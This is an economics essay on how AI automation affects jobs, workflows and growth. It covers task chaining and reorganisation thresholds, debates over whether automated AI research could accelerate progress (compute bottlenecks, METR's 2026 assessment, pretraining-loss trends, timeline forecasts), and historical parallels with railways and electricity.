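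What happens to the consultant depends on whether a machine can do the last task. If the consultant does one task and machines do the other nine, raising the quality of that one task from 90 to 95 percent adds $46 to the report's value. When the consultant did everything, the same improvement added only $19. This is why Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' incomes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in May 2026, suggesting that if AI did 90 percent of a job, everyone would do the other 10 percent. Gans replies that this depends on demand. Cheaper and better legal advice might bring in enough new clients to keep every lawyer busy, or fewer lawyers might be needed to provide the same amount of advice.

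Measures of exposure usually add up a job's exposed tasks and ignore how those tasks fit together. Gans and Goldfarb argue that when tasks are complements, such measures overstate how many workers AI will displace. Two jobs with 50 percent exposure can have very different prospects if AI can do the critical task in one and only the paperwork in the other.

### Checking only the last step

A workflow is a sequence of steps in which each uses the result of earlier ones. In many workflows, people spend much of their time checking what AI produces. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study how firms can reduce this checking. For example, a data scientist might find data, analyse it and draft a report. If AI does only one of these steps, a person has to check the result, but if it does all three in a row, the person can check only the report. Demirer and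 colleagues call a series of consecutive steps done by AI a chain.

A chain of steps needs fewer checks but fails more often, because one bad step spoils the result. If the AI retries the chain until it succeeds, the expected time is the time for one check divided by the probability that every step works.

The following simplified example has a chain of three steps. Each step takes ten minutes by hand, and each check takes six minutes, whether it covers one step or all three.

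| AI's reliability per step | All by hand | AI with a check after every step | One AI chain with a single check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 min | 36 min | 48 min |
| 60% | 30 min | 30 min | 28 min |
| 80% | 30 min | 22.5 min | 12 min |
| 95% | 30 min | 19 min | 7 min |

At 50 percent reliability, the chain works only one time in eight, so the person would spend 48 minutes on checks and is better off doing everything by hand. At 95 percent, the chain works about 86 percent of the time and takes seven minutes. This firm gains nothing from improvements in AI until reliability reaches about 55 percent, when it becomes worth chaining two of the steps and doing the third by hand. From about 62 percent, the full chain is fastest. Demirer and colleagues call these points reorganisation thresholds. Between thresholds, each further improvement in AI brings a smaller benefit than the last, but the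 benefit typically jumps at each threshold.

A chain can even include steps that AI does badly. In one of their examples, AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30 percent of the time. A person could do that step in 6 units of time, while AI would need almost 12, counting the repeated checks. Letting AI do all three steps is still the fastest plan. It takes 15.6 units, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to whichever does it better. The first step takes 25 units by hand, and AI does it reliably, so repeating the whole chain several times takes less time than stopping to do that step by hand.

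The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues describe a workflow with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the two kinds of step alternate, the firm uses no AI. When the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, the firm chains them and gives half of the workflow to AI. A standard exposure score would be the same in both cases.

These results depend on how long the final check takes and whether it catches failures. If checking the end of the three-step chain took as long as three separate checks, or 18 minutes, the chain would take 21 minutes at 95 percent reliability, slightly longer than checking every step. The model also assumes that checks catch every failure. That is reasonable for a program that either passes its tests or doesn't, but a reviewer could easily miss a plausible mistake in the second step of a market analysis.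 Long chains are therefore most attractive where the final result is easy to verify.

Over longer periods, firms can also change which tasks each job includes. In the model, a firm pays for all the skills a job requires, even while the worker does tasks that need few of them. A university pays a professor's full rate for wiping the board, because bringing in someone cheaper in the middle of a lecture would cost more. AI reduces the skill and time that many tasks require, which makes broad jobs cheaper. It can also make it cheaper to pass work from one person to another, for example by writing a summary, and that favours narrow jobs. Demirer and colleagues do not predict which effect will be larger.

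### Do people already use AI in chains?

Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chains in existing data. They used the task lists in O*NET, ratings of which tasks AI could speed up, and Anthropic's records of the tasks people use Claude for. O*NET doesn't say in what order people do their tasks, so the researchers had a language model order them. They also used a catalogue of 525 business processes, such as procurement, in which practitioners had recorded the order.

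The average run of consecutive steps that people gave to AI was 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages were higher than in a thousand random reshuffles of the same data, but averages this low mean that long runs are still rare.

They then compared similar tasks in different occupations. People were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task immediately before, and the gap was about the same for the task immediately after. This gap is sizeable because people used AI for only about 13 percent of all the tasks. Using AI for tasks two places away made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for the type of work.

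Finally, the researchers tested whether scattering the exposed steps reduces the use of AI. Among business processes with the same share of exposed steps, those where these steps were more scattered used AI for fewer steps. The researchers found no clear effect in the occupations, and they suspect that the order suggested by the language model was too rough to reveal one. The evidence from the business processes is also weak in one respect, because the researchers could match only 4 percent of the steps to recorded AI use.

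Demirer and colleagues stress that all three tests show only associations. The records come from many separate conversations with Claude, so they don't show that anyone ran two neighbouring tasks as a chain. Neighbouring tasks may also use the same documents, which would make it convenient to use AI for both even if a person checked the output of each task. The tests support the idea that a task's position in a workflow affects the use of AI, but they provide little evidence of how much time chains save.

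### Learning from the task you hand over

People also learn things from doing one task that help them with the next. In a summary of *Workflows and Automation* quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell gives the example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. AI can now write the code, but if the programmer takes twice as long to debug code they didn't write, using AI saves no time.

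The programmer used to write code for four hours a day and debug it for four. Now AI writes the code and the programmer debugs for eight hours, so automating the writing has saved no time. If AI later learns to debug as well, it will free all eight hours at once. Trammell points out that the same link between tasks would explain why companies don't employ separate coders and debuggers. He also cites a paper by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin that he thinks found much the same thing.

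This effect is more severe than an ordinary weak link, where automating half of the work still cuts its cost by up to half, even when s is 0. In Trammell's example, the saving disappears because the remaining task becomes harder. Workers may therefore keep doing tasks that AI could do, so low AI use in such jobs could be a sensible choice. It is unclear how common this is. A clerk who stops typing addresses probably loses little knowledge that matters for other tasks, but a doctor who stops taking patients' histories might lose a lot.

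Trammell adds that machines may learn from experience too. If handling insurance claims also makes a system better at detecting fraud, automating both jobs could raise output by more than twice as much as automating one. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which doing a task produces data that improves machines at related tasks. Automation can then spread from task to task, or stay within a core of data-rich industries for a long time if little of their data is useful elsewhere.

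### Many jumps at different times

In all of these models, AI can improve steadily while a workplace changes abruptly. Changing a workflow also takes money and effort, which makes the change more abrupt. Suppose the firm with three steps reorganises only when it can save at least ten minutes per job. It will keep doing everything by hand until AI's reliability reaches 67 percent, when its time per job will drop at once from 30 minutes to 20. Demirer and colleagues see such delays as one source of the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology pays off only after firms reorganise around it, and they cite an experiment with startups whose results are consistent with this.

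How suddenly the economy gains from AI depends on how many workflows change at the same time. Suppose 1,000 workflows each account for 0.03 percent of the economy's spending, and AI halves the cost of each one when it becomes reliable enough. If 100 workflows change every year for ten years, each year's changes save about 1.5 percent of spending. The national figures show a steady rise, even though each workflow changes suddenly. If 500 changed in the same year, the saving that year would be 7.5 percent.

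General-purpose models make such coincidences more likely than earlier machines did, because one new release can improve thousands of workflows on the same day. But firms rarely reorganise that quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross studied the American telephone company AT&T, which took nearly a century to replace its switchboard operators with machines. Almost everything else the company did depended on the operators, even though connecting calls looks like a narrow task. AT&T had to adapt both the company and the machines before it could start replacing them. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in large markets, and it spread to others as they grew or the machines improved.

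The last tasks may also take a long time to automate. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, if the stock of capital stays fixed, the share of tasks that people do can fall quickly at first and then ever more slowly. If that share shrank in inverse proportion to time and stood at 40 percent after ten years, it would be 20 percent after twenty years and 10 percent after forty. With weak links, the remaining tasks would hold back output for decades. When people in the model can invest in more capital, however, growth eventually becomes explosive. The slowdown therefore depends on how quickly an economy can build more machines.

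Researchers can't tell from economy-wide statistics how close firms are to their next reorganisation. Demirer and colleagues show that workflow details disappear when their model adds up firms into an economy, so researchers have to measure workflows inside the firm. Timing each step separately isn't enough either. In the three-step illustration, at 95 percent reliability, a researcher who did this would predict a saving of 11 minutes, while a firm that chained the steps would save 23.

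## Whether automated research would bring a sudden jump

In the previous section's models, a single firm can change abruptly, but the economy changes gradually because firms reach their turning points in different years. People who expect a leap think automating AI research could bring those turning points closer together. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, the technology might go from helping office workers to replacing them before most firms have finished installing the earlier versions.

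### What a leap would require

The case for a leap starts with the claim that AI will soon be able to do AI research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) builds a detailed scenario around this claim. It is hard to say how close AI has come. O*NET's tasks for computer scientists, such as analysing problems that involve hardware and software, are too vague to rate. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) instead splits the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). The researchers acknowledge that their ratings are subjective.

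Better AI then has to speed up work on the next AI. Developers already use AI to write code, so some feedback exists, but people disagree about how strong it is. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, wrote a paper on this with seven other economists. In their summary, METR (2026), they write that they are least sure how much a gain in a model's abilities speeds up the discovery of better algorithms for training and running AI. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

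The feedback also has to be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common test that divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how quickly the computing needed for a given performance falls) by the growth rate of research inputs. In many models, the loop explodes if this ratio, called r, is above 1 and fizzles if it is below 1.

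Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips, so doubling the efficiency of its software doubles the number of AI researchers it can run. Suppose also that the first doubling takes six months. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 79 percent as long as the one before, and in the model an infinite number of doublings would take 29 months in total. A real company would reach some physical limit well before that. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the second takes one year and the third takes two years.

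Davidson and Ajeya Cotra of METR both think such an explosion is a serious possibility. Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

Finally, the new systems have to spread quickly. In his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that they would, because he expects later systems to act like a remote colleague whom a firm can hire, without the tedious integration work that early systems need. Firms may still be integrating the early systems when the later ones arrive, so he thinks the economic gain could come rather suddenly. AT&T had to rebuild its operations around a switching machine that did one part of an operator's job, but a system that did the whole job would, at least in principle, fit into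 the existing workflow.

### How much growth comes from research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued against this view in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They were responding to the heads of leading AI companies, who often describe AI's benefits in terms of research. Dario Amodei, for example, listed five ways AI could help humanity, three of which were kinds of research. Erdil and Barnett agree that AI that could only do research would be very valuable, and would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. But they deny that research would be AI's most valuable use.

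Their first evidence is the record of American growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that research by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for public research, for a total of 0.4 points. That is half of TFP growth, but only about 20 percent of the growth in labour productivity, which rose by 1.9 percent a year. More capital per worker explains about half of the growth in labour productivity, and the remainder comes from things like better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods.

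The 20 percent figure is a low estimate because it leaves out research's effect on investment. Firms buy some of their new machinery because research has made it worth buying. In the standard growth model described earlier, a TFP gain of 0.4 points eventually raises labour productivity by about 0.67 points. Research would then explain around 35 percent of the growth, which is still a minority.

Spending data support the same conclusion. The United States spends about 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, and that 1 percent more research raises it by roughly a fifth as much. Even if research caused all TFP growth, which they consider an unsupported assumption, 1 percent more research would raise output only half as much as 1 percent more labour. A company also keeps only part of the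 value of its discoveries, and competitors and customers get the rest. An AI developer can therefore expect more revenue from bookkeeping and customer service than from science.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could automate research before other work. Of the 14 tasks O*NET lists for medical scientists, they judged that six need only abstract reasoning, such as writing, coding or mathematics. These six include writing grant applications and journal articles, but only one of them is among the job's five most important tasks. The most important task is following strict safety procedures with toxic materials, which requires manual work and attention. They argue that an AI able to do the entire job would need such a wide range of abilities that it could already do most other jobs.

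They still expect AI workers to enlarge the economy, which can then pay for more chips and machines and so for more AI workers. Growth could eventually be ten times as fast as today, or faster, but they expect several years or even decades of disruptive automation first.

### Abundant researchers, cures and laboratories

Critics object that historical returns to research are a poor guide to a world with abundant researchers. Those returns reflect the limits of human scientists, who take decades to train and can manage only a few hours of hard thinking a day.

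Erdil and Barnett's own figures give this objection some support. Suppose the first AI workers can do as much as people who together earn a twentieth of the ordinary wage bill. In ordinary jobs, they would add 5 percent to the labour supply and about 3 percent to output. In research, they would double the number of researchers, and if laboratories and equipment doubled too, output would eventually rise by about 9 percent. An AI workforce as large as the existing one would raise output more in ordinary work, by about 52 percent compared with 44 percent in research, because each further doubling of research takes twice as many additional researchers as the one before. So the first AI workers might raise output most in research even if most of the total gain comes from ordinary work. Companies might not put them there, though, because a company keeps only part of the benefit.

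Another objection is that output is the wrong measure. Once a drug's patent runs out, a pill that cures a cancer may add only a few dollars to GDP, though the patient would have given almost anything for it. This is a fair point about well-being, but it doesn't change a forecast of output. Barnett also replies that technological progress takes much more than research. Somebody has to build the instruments, run the trials, make the pill and get it to patients, and AI could speed up all of that work.

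The strongest objection is that AI research could be among the first jobs that AI takes over, even if medical research is among the last. AI researchers work at a computer and don't have to handle tissue samples as medical scientists do. Their salaries are high, so replacing them saves a lot of money. AI companies know the job well and own the records of how their staff do it, and few rules require a person to do it. Many failed attempts are also acceptable in AI research, unlike in surgery, because one brilliant idea can make up for them.

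Erdil and Barnett reply first that AI research also involves running complicated projects over months, which takes more than reasoning. Their second reply is that people have been automating parts of research for decades, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and lately AI coding tools, without a sudden jump in discoveries. That reply was stronger in early 2025, when coding tools could do far less. Their best argument is that AI researchers still need computers for their experiments.

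### Researchers without enough computers

A researcher with a promising idea for training AI usually has to test it by training a model. If AI multiplied the number of researchers at a company by 100 but the company had no additional chips, most of them would be waiting to run experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments. Extra researchers can make up for scarce computing by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones if the elasticity is high, but mostly can't if it is low.

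The table shows the speed of research when the number of researchers grows but computing stays fixed. It assumes the two inputs start out equally important, and a speed of 1 is the starting speed.

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 1.5 | 3.9 | 22 | no limit |

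The gains from adding researchers have a ceiling only if the elasticity is below 1. With ten times the researchers, elasticities of 0.7 and 1 give fairly similar results, so we would learn little from the early stages of an acceleration about whether there is a ceiling.

Erdil and Barnett take the value 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. They estimate that at this value, a loop that runs on software alone would die out before AI became ten times as efficient. They had earlier estimated a roughly 50% chance of a self-sustaining loop if researchers were the only input. They also note that, of the fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental computing and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how well researchers can replace them. Manufacturing is a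 weak guide to AI research, and Erdil and Barnett themselves call the evidence low in quality.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily researchers and computing can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, the two replace each other easily, but in a second model, where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, they are strong complements. With only four companies and ten years of data, it is hard to tell which model is right.

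Growth in computing power also complicates the estimate of r, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs. In one of Davidson's hypothetical examples, a technique gives a 1.1-fold gain in efficiency at a small scale and a fourfold gain at a large one. A company that discovers such a technique while it is also buying chips will measure a large gain, but part of that gain would vanish if its computing power stopped growing. Davidson expects the bias to be small, because companies probably compare models only months apart. In his illustrative figures for a one-year gap, correcting for the bias reduces a gain of about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, which lowers r by roughly a quarter. That reduction would leave an r of 3 well above the threshold but push an r of 1.2 below it.

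Data could be another limit. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for the newer methods. Better algorithms alone may therefore contribute less than the term "algorithmic progress" suggests. This doesn't rule out a feedback loop, because AI can also help to filter and select text.

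If chips are scarce, more efficient software lets a company run more experiments on the ones it has, and AI could help design better chips. But someone still has to manufacture them, so the loop depends on factories, power stations and construction crews. The leap could then continue only with the broad automation that Erdil and Barnett describe.

### Signs of faster research in 2026

The argument was mostly theoretical until the autumn of 2026, when METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 times if the trend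 includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80 percent.

It is still better evidence than most of what came before. In July, METR (2026) had listed estimates that rested on self-reports, including a fourfold productivity gain reported in Anthropic's documentation for one of its models. Anthropic's staff were also merging eight times as much code, but nobody knows how to convert lines of code into research progress.

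Two critics accept that Anthropic sped up but doubt that AI did most of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more computing for experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so to double the pace, AI has to make research labour 3.5 times as productive if computing stays fixed, but only twice as productive if computing also doubles. Tadepalli estimates that, after allowing for this, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computing as the explanation, but experiments use computing too.

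The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests instead that Anthropic may have got the same benefit as OpenAI from training models to reason at length before answering, but later. Each company sped up once. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began this training, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated at around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, in which models get only five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, did not.

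These explanations make different predictions. After a one-time improvement in training, Anthropic's progress would continue at a faster but constant rate. If AI is doing more and more of the research, progress should keep accelerating. If the extra computing caused much of the speedup, progress should slow when growth in the chip supply does. METR's estimate of the current speed can't distinguish these cases, though another year of data might.

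### Pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published in November, provides a second kind of evidence. It reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, comes later. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has never seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

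Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted lines to loss data for 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months.

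The figure of seven depends heavily on how slow the preceding years were. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, but through later stages of training. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 took a year at most, so the loss was then falling at least half as fast as it is now, long before AI could do much research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of human research at once. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's concern about a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts there is one, but the test sample is small.

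Loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives them capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference that came largely from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's falling loss curve and made the same point about reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among downloadable models with the same loss, ability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier. Loss helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it can't show whether people or AI made the improvement, and it has no fixed relation to the value of the work a model can do. A model with a lower loss on code might be much better at designing algorithms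 but hardly better at payroll.

### Forecasts and proofs

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, changed its mind quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

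The group had read METR's report in the meantime, and they calculate from its figures that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 percent. The surprise justifies a large revision if the 1.7 is right, but much of the reason for the revision disappears if Tadepalli or nostalgebraist is right. The group also extended other trends. Their simplest projection of AI's research judgement gives a date in the second half of 2027, and a projection of the productivity gains that researchers report gives mid-2028. These methods use overlapping evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In February, Thomas Kwa of METR had used a simpler model, listed in METR's *Notes*, to project 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032.

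The most direct evidence that AI can do original research comes from mathematics, where AI systems in 2026 proved conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades. These proofs show that AI can do more than recombine what people already know. Pachocki thinks a similar surge of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because a computer can check a proof, failed attempts use few resources, and there are no experiments to wait for. AI research shares some of these advantages, since a training run produces a score, but a large run uses thousands of chips for weeks. Medical research has almost none of these advantages.

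A proof also adds very little to output by itself. The gain comes from what engineers and firms later do with the result, which could take decades, as with the gains from extra research in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

### From faster research to more output

All of this evidence from 2026 concerns the first three steps of the argument for a leap. It makes a strong acceleration of AI research much more plausible than it was when Erdil and Barnett wrote, and it counts against their expectation that AI would transform ordinary work first. But it provides almost no information about how quickly firms would use the resulting systems. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that better AI will remove fewer of the barriers to adoption than people often assume.

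The whole-worker argument is right that a system able to do a whole job would remove one barrier, the need to redesign work around a tool. If the accounts office adopts a tool that reads invoices, the owner has to decide who checks the matches and what happens to creased invoices. A system that could do everything a clerk does would take over the clerk's inbox, and it could learn the office's habits by asking colleagues, as a new employee would.

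Other barriers remain. The owner has to trust the system with clients' bank accounts, and someone has to answer to the tax authority when it makes a mistake. A hospital or a bank may need a regulator's permission. The systems also run on chips that the developer then can't use for research, and METR's economists list the computing needed to run them as a possible bottleneck.

If firms did get past these barriers quickly, output could jump even without faster science. Barnett classified about 34 percent of tasks as ones that can be done remotely. Suppose those tasks also make up 34 percent of spending, AI does all of them at no cost, and the people who used to do them move into the remaining work. Output would then rise by about half, even if tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all (an elasticity of substitution of zero). Spread over three years, that is growth of about 15 percent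 a year; over thirty years, it is about 1.4 percent. The three-year version would require perhaps a third of the workforce to find and learn hands-on jobs almost at once, and better AI wouldn't speed that up much.

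## What earlier technologies show

Earlier machines also took over a large share of human work, but it took decades. Growth accounting, which divides a country's past growth among its sources, gives a rough idea of how much this contributed. The usual method credits part of growth to extra labour and part to extra capital, and calls the rest TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti then ask how much of American TFP growth since 1950 came from better machines, better workers, and machines taking on more tasks.

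### Better machines on more tasks

Their main equation is

TFP growth = improvement in workers and other sources + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − workers' improvement)

"Improvement" here means the yearly increase in how much of a given task a machine or a person can do. Total factor productivity (TFP) in American private business grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital received 35 percent of income. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, and that workers and other sources together contributed about −0.1 percent a year to TFP growth. Machines' faster improvement therefore accounts for essentially all of the growth. Their January draft put the gap at 5 points or more. Ten years after a machine takes over a task, the newer figure implies that it would cost about 30 percent less than a person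 doing the same task, compared with 39 percent less under the earlier one.

Nobody records how fast people improve at each task, so Jones and Tonetti infer it. Output per hour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, rose by 2.3 percent a year. Part of that rise came from people concentrating on fewer tasks as machines took over the others. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. In their model, which uses an elasticity of 0.3, this alone would raise adjusted output per hour by 2.4 percent a year, which leaves none of the rise to attribute to people getting better at their tasks.

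This can be true despite seven decades of rising education because the official TFP figures already remove its effect. In the model, a faster spreadsheet also counts as an improvement in the machine, not in the bookkeeper who uses it. Jones and Tonetti suspect that, without a computer, today's graduates would not be much better than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices.

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that machines kept improving after 1950 but automated no new tasks. At least 87 percent of the later growth in total factor productivity (TFP) disappears, or 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points a year. Spending on the tasks that machines already did would have shrunk as those tasks became cheaper, and by 2023 capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero instead of rising to 42 percent. When they freeze automation in 1987 instead, motor vehicles lose at least 57 percent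 of their TFP growth, retail and software lose 50 percent each, and computer manufacturing loses 20 percent.

This is the best historical evidence for the importance of breadth, but the 87 percent isn't a separate share of growth that belongs to breadth alone. By the same equation, all of the growth would disappear if machines had taken on new tasks without improving any faster than people. Growth needed both the new tasks and the faster improvement, which came partly from research. The accounting therefore supports the view that machines have to spread to many tasks, but it doesn't show how much of the gain to credit to research.

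### ChatGPT as the measuring instrument

The 1.7 percent is the weakest part of this accounting. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry, and then to estimate how much of each task machines did at different dates. For private business, the answers averaged 33 percent in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In January, they warned that this use of ChatGPT was the key "weak link" in their results and that the numbers were likely to change. In the March version, they still call the measurement "heroic".

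They tested how much the results depend on it and on the elasticity. The first row of the table gives upper limits, and the other two give lower limits.

| Private business, 1950–2023 | Main estimate | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers and other sources, % a year | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead over workers, points a year | 3.6 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
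| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 | 87% | 57% | 134% | not given |

If ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one, machines may have improved barely faster than people. The equation would then guarantee a loss of less than 4 percent of TFP growth from freezing automation. An error that large is quite possible, because nobody has an independent count of the tasks that machines did in 1950, and the estimated rate depends on whether a list treats "management" as one task or ten. The January draft had concluded that freezing automation would remove essentially all TFP growth. I trust the direction of the result more than the 87 percent figure.

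### A slow acceleration

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that period without changing the long-run rate. One explanation is that growth would have slowed without them, in which case AI might only be the latest invention that keeps growth at 2 percent.

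Jones and Tonetti's own projection is more optimistic. In their model, automation raises output, which funds research that improves machines, and the better machines then take over more tasks, including research tasks. If machines keep improving at their historical rate, growth rises slowly, from 2.0 percent a year to 2.3 percent by 2040. In the newest figures, from Jones's May 2026 slides, income per person is 4 percent above its old trend in 2040, 15 percent above in 2060 and 38 percent above in 2080. The March figures were 3, 13 and 35 percent.

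In a second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, when income is 3.2 times the level on its old trend. This scenario starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7 percent, more than twice the historical rate, so it is more useful as an extreme case than as a forecast.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to economists' belief in weak links. But the two scenarios in the March version use the same elasticity. The difference between them comes from how fast machines improve, and historical data can't settle how fast AI will improve. Bayesian Investor points out that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much about general-purpose AI. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by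 2040 because robots will soon do most physical work, a forecast that depends on robots matching typical workers by about 2030.

The projection also depends on what happens to displaced workers. In a simpler calculation, Jones and Tonetti value cognitive work at a third of GDP and suppose that machines do all of it, in unlimited amounts. Output rises by only about 18 percent because the amount of other work stays the same. If everyone who did cognitive work moved into the remaining tasks and was equally productive there, the same elasticity would give a gain of about 78 percent.

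GDP would be a poor guide to whether machines will eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti compare a world where this happens with one where 3 percent of tasks always need people. Growth eventually explodes in the first world and falls to about 0.5 percent a year in the second, but at the historical rate of improvement, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years.

### Railways and the next-best alternative

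Averages for the whole economy don't show the gains from individual technologies. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel asked how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railways, which many historians had considered indispensable. He compared railways with the next-best alternative, boats and wagons.

Fogel estimated what it would have cost to send the railways' freight by water and road, and subtracted what it cost by rail. He included the cost of holding extra stock, because boats were slow and canals froze in winter. He called the difference the social saving, and put it below 3 percent of national output for farm goods and below 5 percent for all freight. The economy was growing by roughly 4 percent a year, so a lack of railways would have delayed its 1890 level of output by only about a year.

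The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a clerk can process an invoice for $3, ordinary software can do it for $1, and AI can do it for 80 cents. AI then adds 20 cents of value per invoice, not the $2.20 saved relative to the clerk.

Fogel's method has the same limits as Hulten's theorem, because it values a technology by what it saves on existing work. It leaves out the gains from factories that opened or grew because railways brought them customers. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, included these gains for American manufacturing and estimated that national productivity in 1890 would have been more than a quarter lower without railways. Their estimate is much larger than Fogel's because many factories were too small, in the sense that an extra worker or machine produced much more than it cost. The country therefore gained a lot when railways helped these factories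 expand. The estimate relies on a model of how inefficient the economy was, but it shows that the gains from a widely used technology can be several times what it saves on existing work.

### Factories built around a shaft

Electricity took much longer to produce large economic gains than its early uses suggested. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the US until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* The economic historian Paul David examined the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), using records of factories' power sources and productivity growth.

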